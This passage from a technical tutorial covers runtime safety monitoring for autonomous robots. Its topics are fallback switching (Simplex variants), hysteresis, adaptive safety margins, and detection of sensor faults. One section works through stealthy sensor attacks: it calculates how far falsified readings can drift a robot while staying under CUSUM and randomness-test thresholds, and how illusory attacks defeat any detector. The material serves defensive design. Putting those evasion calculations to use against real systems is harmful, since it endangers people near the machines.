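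Both detectors caught all 92 cases of heavy rain. Raising the first detector's threshold removed its two false alarms but delayed detection by two frames, during which the car would travel about 2.5 m at its initial speed. The second network scores how far an image lies from the centre of the training images. With this network, the longer window had a shorter delay and fewer false alarms, which supports combining evidence from many frames.

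The zero false-alarm counts are weak evidence of a low rate because the 108 normal drives lasted about seven seconds each, or less than 13 minutes in total. Seeing no false alarm in that time is compatible with a true rate of one every four or five minutes. Establishing a rate of one per shift would require many shifts of normal data.

### When deployment differs from calibration

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a failure detector for two-armed robots but warns that its guarantee does not strictly hold in deployment, where surroundings change, operators behave differently, hardware wears and sensors drift. In the warehouse, dust on the lens might raise the average score by one standard deviation without making the robot less safe. A CUSUM set to detect shifts of that size cannot distinguish the dust from a fault. It will raise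 an alarm about 1.3 seconds after the shift and after every restart, until someone cleans the lens or recalibrates the monitor.

A change can also lower the scores. If a software update smooths the depth images, normal readings become less noisy and their scores fall. The old threshold is then too high, so faults take longer to detect, but staff would probably see the change as an improvement because there are fewer false alarms.

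*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* cites a proof that conformal calibration still works for many kinds of dependent data, with a penalty on the promised rate. When conditions change, the penalty can be as large as the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. If that distance is 0.1 for the highest score in a shift, a promised false alarm rate of 5% could become 15%.

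When deployment matches calibration, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) proves that they can stay perfectly even after a drastic change, which makes the change undetectable from the p-values. This can happen even when the score makes full use of the normal distribution.

An operator can still check the false alarm rate in service. If the monitor was calibrated to give false alarms in one shift in 20, the chance of false alarms in four or more of the first 20 shifts is below 2%, so that result would be a good reason to record new normal shifts and set a new threshold. Missed alarms are much harder to count, because a fault that triggers no alarm and causes no harm usually leaves no record.

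## When to switch to the fallback and when to switch back

The basic Simplex decision module compares the robot's distance to a person's zone with its braking distance one frame later. It assumes the brakes respond immediately and the measured distance is exact. A working robot needs a rule that allows for slow switching and imprecise readings.

### The switching condition

Let x be the robot's current state, T the longest time that can pass before the fallback acts, and R the set of states from which the fallback keeps the robot safe. The primary controller may continue only if

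Reach(x, T) ⊆ R

where Reach(x, T) contains every state the robot could get to within T, whatever commands the primary sends.

The warehouse robot decides every 0.05 s. Suppose that switching takes another 0.1 s and that the measured distance can be off by 0.2 m. At 2 m/s, the monitor must then hand over at

0.1 m (until the next decision) + 0.2 m (switching) + 1 m (braking) + 0.2 m (position error) = 1.5 m

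If people may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover another 1.7 m before it stops, and the switching distance grows to 3.2 m.

The words "whatever commands" matter most at low speed. A standing robot has no braking distance, but it needs more than the 0.2 m for position error because the primary could start it moving within T. If the robot can accelerate at 2 m/s², it could reach 0.3 m/s in that time. It would cover about 4.5 cm while speeding up and braking, so it needs 0.245 m.

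*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018), a framework for programming robots, uses this condition with T equal to two decision periods, one until the decision module next runs and one for the fallback to take over. Its safety proof requires no information about the primary except the range of commands it can send. The drawback is that the robot switches to the fallback even when the primary was about to brake. A less cautious version, like the original frame-by-frame check, simulates only the command the primary has proposed.

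### When the position error has no known bound

Engineers can measure the braking distance and the switching time on a test track. The position error is harder to measure because it depends on what is in front of the camera. If the error can be as large as e, the switching distance is 1.3 m + e, so engineers can't choose a distance that is sure to be large enough unless they know e.

At full speed, the error from a frozen depth camera passes the 0.2 m allowance in the third frame without triggering the switching condition. A larger allowance only delays this. With the allowance e set to 2 m, the robot would have to slow down or stop 3.3 m from anyone, and the error would still pass the allowance if the camera froze for just over a second.

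Desai and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming trusted state estimates that are accurate within bounds. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* shows that when readings are corrupted, two different trajectories can produce identical sequences of measurements, so no rule that uses only those measurements can distinguish the trajectories. If a monitor's errors are instead random, with known rates and delays, engineers can at least bound the chance of failure over a mission.

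An observation monitor must therefore be able to trigger the fallback by itself, even when the state monitor reports plenty of room. The sum must also include the observation monitor's detection delay, because a freeze that lasts only two frames before the alarm uses up the whole 0.2 m.

### Black-Box Simplex

The condition also requires the set R. For a robot that brakes in a straight line, R follows from one inequality. For a group of aircraft that avoid each other using neural networks, nobody may be able to calculate it in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the advance proof with a check at every step:

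1. The primary controller proposes a command.
2. A second controller, which nobody has verified either, extends this command into a full sequence, such as "this command, then brake".
3. The decision module simulates the sequence on a model of the machine. It accepts the sequence only if no state along the way breaks a limit and the machine could repeat the last command forever without breaking one.
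4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and sends its first command. If the sequence fails, or the check takes too long, the module sends the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

The machine always has a safe sequence stored, provided that it starts with one and the model is accurate, because the module replaces a sequence only with another that has passed the check. This holds even if both controllers are wrong. Control returns to the primary automatically, since its command goes through as soon as a new sequence passes.

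A module that rejected every proposal would satisfy the same safety theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one. It shows that the primary controller stays in control throughout if its commands always leave a path to safety, and the second controller and the module find such a path whenever one exists. Fallback-Safe MPC also requires the normal and emergency plans to share their first command, but Black-Box Simplex accepts controllers of any design.

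In one simulation, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times. All the robots arrived, and no two came closer than 1.724 units, just above the required minimum of 1.7. In another test, F-16s flew towards the centre of a circle using neural networks derived from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. They had to stay at least 1,500 feet apart. With three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet under the networks alone, but Black-Box Simplex kept them 1,602 feet apart. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but made long detours, and the closest pair was 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex interfered less, with the closest pair 1,600 feet apart. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept every pair at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

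The method aims for a margin of half a foot, because the module permits anything above the limit. That margin is safe only if the model and the measured positions are exact, as they were in the aircraft simulations. For seven of the robots, Mehmood and colleagues also calculated all the positions that bounded sensor errors would allow, which took about 1.5 milliseconds. Simulating the aircraft takes more computation. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so if it simulated 15 in turn, it would cover only about seven seconds of each one's flight in the two seconds between decisions.

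The stored sequence is a fixed list of commands, so a robot can carry it out without a camera. But if the camera froze before the module's last check, the module approved that list for the wrong position.

### Neural Simplex

In the original Simplex architecture, a primary controller that had proposed an unrecoverable command stayed disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the primary while the fallback is in control, then switches back automatically.

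While the fallback is in control, the primary keeps proposing commands that the machine does not carry out. A simulator computes what each command would have done. Commands that would have triggered the fallback receive a large penalty, and the others receive a reward based on performance. A reinforcement learning algorithm uses these penalties and rewards to update the primary's network.

They tested this on a simulated rover with 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s. Over 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456, which provided about 71,000 updates. They then ran the primary without any protection from 1,000 starting points:

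| Updates | Would have triggered the fallback | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which concentrated on situations the rover had encountered, helped more than three million further samples of ordinary training. A developer who stopped the updates early would have had a safer rover than the original, but one that timed out more often. In a second test, on a simulated artificial pancreas whose controller Phan and colleagues had deliberately undertrained, 61 updates reduced the number of runs that reached an unrecoverable state from 1,000 out of 1,000 to zero.

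How the primary learns from its mistakes also matters. An experiment on a balancing task compared networks penalized for unrecoverable commands with networks trained behind a safety filter. The filter replaced such commands with safe ones, so the second group never experienced the consequences of its own bad commands. Without the filter, that group proposed unrecoverable commands in all 1,000 test runs, and the penalized group did so in none.

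Neural Simplex assumes the controllers know the full state. If the fallback took over because of a frozen camera, the simulator used for retraining would start from a false position and could reward commands that lead into a person's zone. A designer should therefore turn off retraining after an observation alarm. Retraining also changes what counts as normal behaviour, so a detector such as FIPER, which relies on the primary's internal features, would need a new threshold.

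### Hysteresis

Suppose the warehouse robot has stopped near a person and returns control to the primary as soon as the switching condition allows, at a measured distance of 0.245 m. The primary accelerates, the condition fails one frame later, and the brakes come on 0.1 s after that. The robot has lurched 4.5 cm towards the person. A few centimetres of noise in the next reading can satisfy the condition again, so the robot could lurch about three times a second. None of these movements breaks the safety limit, but they wear out the brakes, shake the load and alarm the person.

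The usual remedy is hysteresis, which means requiring more distance to switch back to the primary than to hand over to the fallback. If the robot waits until the distance is 2.5 m before switching back, the primary can accelerate as hard as possible for a full second and cover 1 m before reaching the 1.5 m at which a robot at full speed must hand over. Unless the readings jump, the alternation is now at least ten times slower than when it repeated every two decisions. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves in general that a hysteresis band guarantees a minimum time between switches. The drawback is that the robot stays parked while anybody stands within 2.5 m.

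Phan and colleagues used the same method for their rover. At full speed, the rover switched to the fallback when its next step would leave less than 0.41 m to an obstacle, and it switched back at 0.81 m. For the pancreas, they instead simulated the primary for ten time units and returned control to it only if the fallback would not have to take over again in that time. This test permits an earlier return when the primary is about to steer away from danger, but it depends on the simulation being accurate.

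Desai and colleagues return control to the primary once the system is inside a smaller, "safer" region, where no command can take it out of the safe region within two decision periods. Their conditions guarantee that the primary then keeps control for at least one period. For the warehouse robot that is only 0.05 s, so a designer who wants to prevent lurching has to make the gap wider than the proof requires.

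### Minimum dwell time

Alternation can also make a robot unstable. Two controllers that would each bring it back to its path may drive it away from the path when they take turns, because the error can grow just after a switch before it starts to shrink. Suppose that, t steps after taking over, each controller guarantees an error of at most κρᵗ times its initial size, with κ above 1 and ρ below 1. The error is certain to shrink between switches only if each controller runs for at least τ steps, where

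τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) uses this minimum dwell time to keep the state bounded. With κ = 2 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum is seven steps. Switching every three steps could multiply the error by 1.46 per switch and by more than 40 over ten switches.

The formula holds only if every controller is stable, which nobody can guarantee for an unverified primary. A Simplex design should also apply the waiting time only to the fallback, because an emergency handover could come too late if the primary also had to keep control for seven steps.

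In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) tested a fixed dwell time on a simulated delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They point out that stability is necessary for safety but not sufficient, since a robot may hit something while returning to its path. Their fallback was a simple steering rule at up to 0.5 m/s. They ran it about 1.2 million times from different positions and angles to find where it could recover. In the region they chose, the largest deviation was 0.681 m and the slowest recovery took 12.45 s, which they used as the dwell time. They also subtracted 0.05 m for the distance the robot can move in one control period.

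They tried two learned primary controllers, one fully trained and one that they stopped training early to make it unsafe. On a track with square corners, the results were:

| Controller | Largest deviation | Average speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s |
| Undertrained primary alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s |
| Undertrained primary with fallback | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s |
| Fully trained primary alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s |
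| Fully trained primary with fallback | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s |

Both combinations stayed within 1 m but were hardly faster than the fallback alone. The robot covers 6.2 m in 12.45 s at 0.5 m/s, most of a 7.5 m side of the track, so it was nearly at the next corner before the primary could take over again. On a smoothly curving track, the fully trained primary lost almost no speed.

The deviations of 0.936 m and 0.708 m also exceed the simulated worst case of 0.681 m. Jäger and colleagues attribute the larger one to sharp corners that their random practice paths had not covered. The robot stayed within its limit because the limit left a margin above the simulated worst case, but both deviations would have exceeded a limit of 0.7 m.

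A follow-up paper, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), replaces the fixed wait with a test of the robot's state. The test combines the robot's sideways and heading errors into one number, V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P weights the errors. When V(x) is below a level c, the fallback provably brings the robot back to its path. The fallback returns control when V(x) ≤ αc, where α < 1 provides hysteresis, so a robot that recovers in two seconds no longer has to wait twelve. The new version also chooses between several fallback controllers. It can only switch to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so the fallbacks cannot alternate endlessly. The decision module took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, and the system remained safe when the researchers injected faults.

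### Returning after an observation alarm

These return rules all use the measured state, which an observation alarm puts in doubt. Waiting for the anomaly score to fall can be unsafe. If a camera freezes and the robot brakes to a halt, a dynamics model predicts that the next image will look like the last one. The frozen image matches this prediction, so the residual drops to zero. A robot that treated this as a recovery would start moving again with a frozen camera. If the next alarm took 1.3 seconds, the robot would travel more than 2.5 m before it stopped, and it could then repeat the cycle.

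The alarm should stay on until something shows that the sensor works. The robot could check for new timestamps and normal pixel noise, or compare the camera's readings with a laser scanner's. It could also move a short distance to test whether the image changes, but only if another sensor shows that the space is clear.

Requiring human approval to return control is the most cautious rule, and it suits faults that a robot cannot diagnose. But if a person has to approve every return, most of the alarms they review will be false. The warehouse could sensibly return control automatically after a state alarm, once there is enough room, and require approval after an observation alarm unless a direct test has found the cause and shown that it is gone.

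When stopping for approval is impractical, the robot can plan when to switch back from the fallback. *Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) does this for a simulated car that has an occlusion monitor for its cameras and the OOD detector of Cai and Koutsoukos. The car switches to the fallback based on a quick estimate of speed and collision risk. To decide when to switch back, a planner simulates possible changes in traffic, weather and sensor faults over the next three stretches of road. The planner penalizes repeated switching, but never penalizes a switch into the fallback. The car may not switch back at intersections, at roundabouts or during lane changes.

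Luo and colleagues compared the planner with a rule that used the quick estimate both to switch to the fallback and to switch back. They drove each version 30 times on each of four tracks, with the centre camera permanently covered from a random moment. The quick rule failed to finish 33 of its 120 runs, and the planner 6. The planner returned control more often than the quick rule on two of the tracks, so it did not do better simply by switching less. A version that never returned control failed 31 times, 30 of them on a track that the fallback could not complete even by itself, so staying in the fallback is safe only if it can handle the road.

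### Widening the safety margin as uncertainty grows

With a hard switch, the robot acts on slightly hazy images as if they were perfect until the score crosses the threshold, and then it stops. A graded response makes the robot more cautious as its uncertainty rises. Blending the two controllers' commands can be a dangerous way to do this. If the primary controller steers left around a pallet and the fallback steers right, the averaged command drives the robot straight into it.

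Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, adjust the safety margin instead. Their method builds on a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. In its simplest form, a filter picks the command closest to the primary's proposal that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −a × h

The constant a sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge, and the permitted rate falls to zero at the edge itself. To allow for perception errors, the filter requires dh/dt to be higher by an amount proportional to an error margin ε. Earlier methods kept ε fixed, which fails when an unfamiliar image produces a larger error than anyone expected. ATOM-CBF calculates it for every observation:

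ε = φ × (uncertainty of the perception network)

The factor φ is the largest ratio of actual error to uncertainty in a set of familiar observations, excluding those with unusual uncertainty scores.

Suppose φ is 0.1 m and the warehouse camera normally has an uncertainty of 2, which gives the usual margin of 0.2 m. If fog raises the uncertainty to 12, the margin becomes 1.2 m and the switching distance at full speed becomes 2.5 m. A robot 2 m from a zone can then continue at about 1.5 m/s as long as it does not accelerate, whereas a hard switch would have stopped it.

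Yun and Azizan trained a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car to locate small round obstacles with a laser scanner, then gave it large squares, triangles and stars. They ran each filter 1,000 times:

| Filter | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Collided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive margin, uncertainty from one network (SCOD) | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
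| Adaptive margin, uncertainty from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The ensemble detected novelty better, with an AUROC of 0.997 against 0.956, but its uncertainty rose so sharply on new shapes that the car usually got stuck. AUROC doesn't measure how much higher the unfamiliar observations score, which matters when the response is graded. Calibration also affected how often the car reached the goal. When Yun and Azizan left the unusual observations in the calibration set, the share of successful SCOD runs fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

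They also tested a simulated four-legged robot in fog, with a controller that steered it straight at an obstacle. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without the margin and in none with it. These results are strong but come with no guarantee. In the car test, the SCOD margin covered the actual distance error in only 21% of cases, so it was not an upper limit on the error. The method also depends on the uncertainty rising when perception fails, which may not happen if the image freezes but looks ordinary.

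### Steering away from unfamiliar states

Sometimes a robot's own actions lead it into unfamiliar situations. For example, an arm that pulls a block from a tower at an odd angle may topple the tower in a way the robot has never seen. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses a filter that keeps the robot from reaching such states.

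The filter contains a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers (the latent state z) and predicts how each action will change z. An earlier version used these predictions to check whether any sequence of actions could still avoid a known failure. But a world model can be wrong about situations it has not learned. In one example, a simulated car drove into a danger zone that was missing from the training data, and the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

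Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure their disagreement u. Their filter treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right, using the safety score

min(ℓ(z), k(ε − u))

where ℓ(z) is negative in known failures, ε is now the disagreement threshold and k is a scaling factor. The score is negative if the model predicts a known failure or if the prediction is too uncertain to trust. The filter looks ahead for actions that keep the score positive. It lets the primary's action through if such actions will still exist afterwards, and otherwise substitutes one of its own. Conformal calibration on familiar runs sets ε.

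In simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of three without dropping the top one. Over 1,000 starts, it failed 41% of the time without a filter, 30% with the earlier filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter overrode 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the earlier one, and the share of runs that neither succeeded nor failed rose from 1% to 8%. A real arm playing Jenga also toppled the tower less often when the researchers replayed 50 failed attempts through the new filter. A 20% failure rate is still far too high for a robot near people. The method also assumes that the robot starts in a familiar state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions, so it doesn't cover many of the faults an observation monitor has to handle.

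### Choosing between a hard switch and a graded response

A hard switch is preferable when a sensor may have failed outright, because a graded response still relies on that sensor. A hard switch is also easier to verify, since the fallback can be as simple as braking. A wider margin suits gradual problems such as fog, where the camera still provides useful information and frequent stops would be disruptive. Filters that avoid unfamiliar states suit tasks in which the robot can choose a more familiar action, but they cannot prevent anomalies that the robot's actions don't cause, such as fog.

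A robot can combine these methods as long as the hard switch overrides the others. The warehouse robot could slow down as the fog thickens, then brake if its uncertainty passes a fixed limit, if no permitted command remains, or if a timestamp check detects a frozen camera. It should also report when a wide margin has kept it stopped for more than a few seconds, because being stuck doesn't trigger an alarm by itself and the robot may be blocking an exit.

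## Sensor attacks that stay below the alarm threshold

A stealthy attack falsifies sensor readings while keeping the anomaly score below the threshold, so the fallback never takes over. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) cites a demonstration in which researchers used false GPS signals to steer a yacht slowly off its route. Designers cannot always detect such an attack, but they can often calculate the most harm it could do while undetected.

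### The drift that a CUSUM permits

Suppose the warehouse robot drives down a long aisle lined with packing benches. Its map marks a protective zone around each bench, and its planned path runs 0.5 m clear of the zones. The wheel encoders predict how the robot's sideways position changes between readings, and the camera measures that position 20 times a second. The residual r is the camera's reading minus the prediction. The estimator corrects the prediction by a fraction K of the residual, called the gain:

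new estimate = prediction + K × r

The monitor is a CUSUM on absolute residuals, which Bonczek and colleagues analyse. Unlike the likelihood version used to set thresholds earlier, it needs no model of the fault:

S = max(0, previous S + |r| − b), with an alarm when S > τ

The allowance b covers normal noise. If normal residuals follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, |r| averages about 0.8σ, so b has to be larger than that or S will climb when nothing is wrong. With σ and b both at 5 mm, a threshold τ of 60 mm gives roughly one false alarm per eight-hour shift.

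A residual of exactly b adds nothing to S, so an attacker can hold the residual at 5 mm without raising the sum. With K = 0.5, each reading then moves the estimate by 2.5 mm, and the estimate drifts at 5 cm/s. The controller steers to keep the estimated position on the path, so the robot itself moves off the path at the same speed. After 10 seconds, or 20 m of driving, it is 0.5 m off the path, which is the whole margin.

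No other pattern of readings can do much worse. Each reading raises S by at least |r| − b, so if S starts at zero and stays at or below τ for n readings, the absolute residuals in that time add up to at most nb + τ. Suppose that the encoders are accurate and nothing else corrects the estimate. Its error is then K times the sum of the residuals, which gives

error ≤ K × (nb + τ)

The threshold τ adds to the undetected error only once, while the allowance b adds to it with every reading. In the example, τ adds 3 cm in total and b adds 5 cm every second, so the worst attack uses up the margin in 9.4 seconds. Halving τ would extend this to 9.7 seconds but cause a false alarm about every two minutes. Lowering b helps a little more, but b must stay above 4 mm, so the drift cannot fall below 4 cm/s.

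A smaller gain helps much more. With K = 0.1 the permitted drift is 1 cm/s, because the estimator relies more on the wheels and less on the camera. But it also corrects genuine errors more slowly. If a wheel slips, an estimator with K = 0.5 halves the resulting error with each reading, while one with K = 0.1 takes about seven readings to halve it.

The error in a position estimate can grow without limit because nothing corrects it. Bonczek and colleagues show that the error levels off for quantities with stable dynamics. Speed is an example, since friction makes the effect of past errors fade.

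### Testing whether residuals look random

Normal residuals are positive about as often as negative and arrive in no particular order. A residual that stays at +5 mm is small enough to pass the CUSUM but is plainly not random. Bonczek and colleagues therefore add two tests that examine a sliding window of recent residuals.

The first, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, ranks the residuals in the window by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative residuals separately. In a window of 100, each sum should be about 2,525, with a standard deviation of 291. If every residual is positive, the sums are 5,050 and 0, each almost nine standard deviations from the expected value.

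The second test counts runs, which are stretches where the residuals keep rising or keep falling. A window of 100 random residuals has about 66 runs. If the residuals repeatedly rise three times and then fall once, the window has about 50, and the test flags it even if positive and negative values balance.

They simulated a ground vehicle with a falsified speed sensor, and set every detector to raise an alarm in 5% of normal steps. The table shows how often each one raised an alarm:

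| Detector | No attack | Constant push in one direction | Repeating pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signed-rank test | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Runs test | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |
| Threshold on single residuals | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |

Each randomness test detected the attack it was suited to but missed the other, and the two standard detectors missed both. The team then falsified the heading sensor of a real vehicle travelling at 0.15 m/s. Under both attacks, the vehicle drove into a taped-off area. The single-residual detector did not detect either attack, but the alarm rate of the matching randomness test rose each time.

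*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a related monitor that needs no stored window. It combines the residuals from all sensors into one number and counts how often that number falls above or below its usual median. Too few counts in one direction are treated as suspicious, as are too many, so the monitor can also flag readings with unnaturally little noise. In simulation, it detected a constant attack and an alternating attack that left a CUSUM's alarm rate unchanged. However, the falsified readings contained no noise, which made them easier to tell from real ones. Bonczek and Bezzo warn that an attacker could change the size of the residuals while keeping the combined number randomly above or below its median, so the monitor has to run alongside a CUSUM.

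An attacker who knows about the signed-rank test can still push the estimate, but only with some of the readings. Suppose a fraction q of the residuals are large and positive, and the rest are small and negative. The attack passes the test only if the ranks of the negative residuals add up to about half the total of all ranks. These are the lowest ranks, so in a window of ℓ residuals they add up to about (1 − q)²ℓ²/2, while half the total is about ℓ²/4. So (1 − q)² must be at least 1/2, which limits q to 29.3%.

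If a detector checks single residuals and raises one false alarm per shift, an attacker can push every residual up to 24 mm. The cap reduces the average push to 7 mm.

| Monitor on the warehouse robot | Permitted drift | Time to use up 0.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold on single residuals | 24 cm/s | 2.1 s |
| The same, with signed-rank test | 7 cm/s | 7.1 s |
| CUSUM, τ = 60 mm | 5 cm/s, plus 3 cm once | 9.4 s |
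| CUSUM, τ = 30 mm | 5 cm/s, plus 1.5 cm once | 9.7 s |
| CUSUM, τ = 60 mm, K = 0.1 | 1 cm/s, plus 0.6 cm once | 49 s |

Adding the signed-rank test to the CUSUM would not change the last three rows. The CUSUM limits the sum of the residuals, and residuals of 17 mm on 29% of readings add up to the same total as residuals of 5 mm on all of them. Only a threshold below about 12 mm would rule this out, and it would cause constant false alarms. Counting large residuals would work better. In normal operation, only about one reading in 1,500 is off by 17 mm or more, so a monitor that counted these readings would soon raise an alarm during such an attack.

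Randomness tests also take time: a window of 100 readings lasts five seconds on the robot, and the estimate can move 28 cm in that time. Like the likelihood CUSUM, these tests treat normal residuals as independent, so correlated camera frames cause extra false alarms unless the designer corrects for the correlation.

### The limit on what any detector can do

Each new test forces the attacker to imitate normal readings more closely. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory Attacks*, consider how this ends. They measure how far an attack changes what the victim observes by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity that also determines a CUSUM's delay, taken here over a whole run of observations and actions. If the divergence is at most ε, then every detector that relies on those observations must satisfy

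α log(α/(1 − β)) + (1 − α) log((1 − α)/β) ≤ ε

where α is the false alarm rate and β the rate of missed alarms. With a false alarm rate of 3% and ε = 0.1, no detector can catch more than about 17% of attacks. With ε = 0, the detection rate must equal the false alarm rate. A detector that flags 3% of normal runs then flags 3% of attacked ones, and collecting more data or training a larger network makes no difference. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

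In one example, an agent starts in one of two states, the first with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, and each state has its own correct action. An ordinary attacker always shows the agent the wrong state, so the agent always acts wrongly. But the agent also observes the first state two-thirds of the time instead of one-third, and a detector can pick up this change over many runs.

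The perfect attack always misrepresents the first state but misrepresents the second only half the time. The victim observes the first state with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, exactly as often as without an attack. It now acts correctly only when the second state occurs and the attacker leaves it alone, which also has probability 1/3. The paper gives an expected reward of 1 without an attack, 0 under the ordinary attack and 1/6 under the perfect one. These figures fit a reward of 2 for the correct action in the first state and 1/2 in the second:

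- No attack: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1
- Perfect attack: 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6

If both correct actions earned 1, the perfect attack would leave the victim with 1/3.

In the warehouse, the first state could be an aisle with a person in it and the second an empty aisle. If an attacker hides every person and inserts one into half the images of empty aisles, the share of images with people stays the same. The robot would then drive into every occupied aisle. The attacker gives up some disruption to stay hidden, but the disruption that remains could still injure people.

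### Results against a dynamics model and human observers

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated control tasks. They gave the victim a strong monitor, combining the dynamics model PEDM with a CUSUM that raised a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. The learned illusory attack keeps the divergence small but not zero. It had the same limit as the standard attack on how much it could change each observation, while the perfect attack's limit was five times as large.

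| Task | Reward without attack | Standard attack: detected, reward | Learned illusory attack: detected, reward | Perfect illusory attack: detected, reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | −189 | 100%, −1,387 | 3.6%, −980 | 3.0%, −1,205 |
| CartPole | 500 | 100%, 9 | 3.7%, 11 | 3.1%, 30 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 100%, −1,644 | 0%, −241 | 2.9%, 6 |
| Hopper | 958 | 96%, −762 | 1.6%, −261 | 3.1%, 679 |

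The monitor caught nearly every standard attack, so it would have been a good defence against an attacker who did not try to evade it. But it flagged the perfect attacks only about as often as normal episodes, as the theory predicts. These attacks cut reward by 94% on CartPole, where the victim balances a pole on a cart, but by only 29% on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot.

People did no better. Ten graduate students watched short clips of Pendulum and CartPole and marked any that seemed to show a different system from the one in the introductory video. They marked 81% to 83% of the clips with standard attacks, 32% of those with illusory attacks and 34% of those with no attack. Ten participants are too few to rule out a modest difference between the last two rates. The 34% false-alarm rate suggests that the clips were hard to judge, and some lasted only ten frames. Still, a remote operator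 who watches only the falsified feed is unlikely to be a reliable second check.

Training the policy to tolerate false readings did not solve the problem either. Randomised smoothing improved the victim's performance by 61% on average against small perturbations, but by 15% when the perturbations were four times as large. Adversarial training, in which the policy practises against a learned attacker, improved performance by 10% and 8% respectively.

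These attackers could falsify everything the victim observed and knew exactly how the simulated system behaved, advantages that a real attacker may lack. For the perfect attacks, they also had to control the first observation. They misrepresented the system's starting state, then showed the victim a consistent but false history from that point on.

A trusted starting position removes much of the attacker's freedom. Suppose the warehouse robot knows where it starts and has accurate wheel encoders. To go undetected, the false residuals must average zero and be independent of one another, like normal ones, so the attacker cannot push the position estimate steadily in one direction. The error then grows only as a random walk, with a standard deviation of about K × σ × √n. That is 3.5 cm after ten seconds and 9 cm after a minute, compared with 50 cm and 3 m for the constant push. The robot is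 in effect driving without its camera, which it can do safely for a short time. Knowing the starting position doesn't protect against an attacker who hides a person, because it doesn't help the robot predict who will walk into the aisle.

In an earlier version of the paper, from 2022, Franzmeyer and colleagues also prove that some environments permit no perfect illusory attack. In both versions, they conclude that software that examines the observations is unlikely to be enough, and that systems need some observation channels that an attacker cannot alter.

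### Forcing false alarms

An attacker may also want to trigger the alarm. Taping over the warehouse robot's camera stops the robot within a second or so, whatever the threshold, and requires no knowledge of the detector. In San Francisco in 2023, activists immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. Both attacks work even if the detector makes no mistake, because the observation really is abnormal and the attacker exploits the machine's cautious response to it.

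A forced stop is usually less harmful than a collision, but it can still be serious because the attacker chooses where it happens. The stopped agent might block a fire exit or an ambulance. A fallback that is safe in most places is therefore inadequate if an attacker can trigger it where stopping is dangerous. Ghafouri and Koutsoukos (2016), in *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks*, require their system to prevent deadlock as well as collisions, because false position readings could cause either.

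Making the monitor less sensitive is a poor remedy for false alarms. Someone could still easily cause them with a roll of tape, and a higher threshold or allowance would let a stealthy attacker alter sensor readings further without being detected. A patient attacker could cause false alarms until the staff adjust the monitor, then start a slow drift in the readings. Operators should treat a cluster of unexplained stops as a possible attack and should not recalibrate the monitor on data recorded during it.

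A better defence is to limit the disruption an attacker can cause by forcing a stop. If the laser scanner still works, the robot can drive to a parking bay at walking pace instead of stopping in the aisle. A quick inspection and restart also helps, as long as the restart follows a direct test of the sensor. Physical sabotage is visible and usually requires the attacker to be present, so ordinary security measures such as access control and video recording work better against it than against false data sent over a network.

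### Independent sensors

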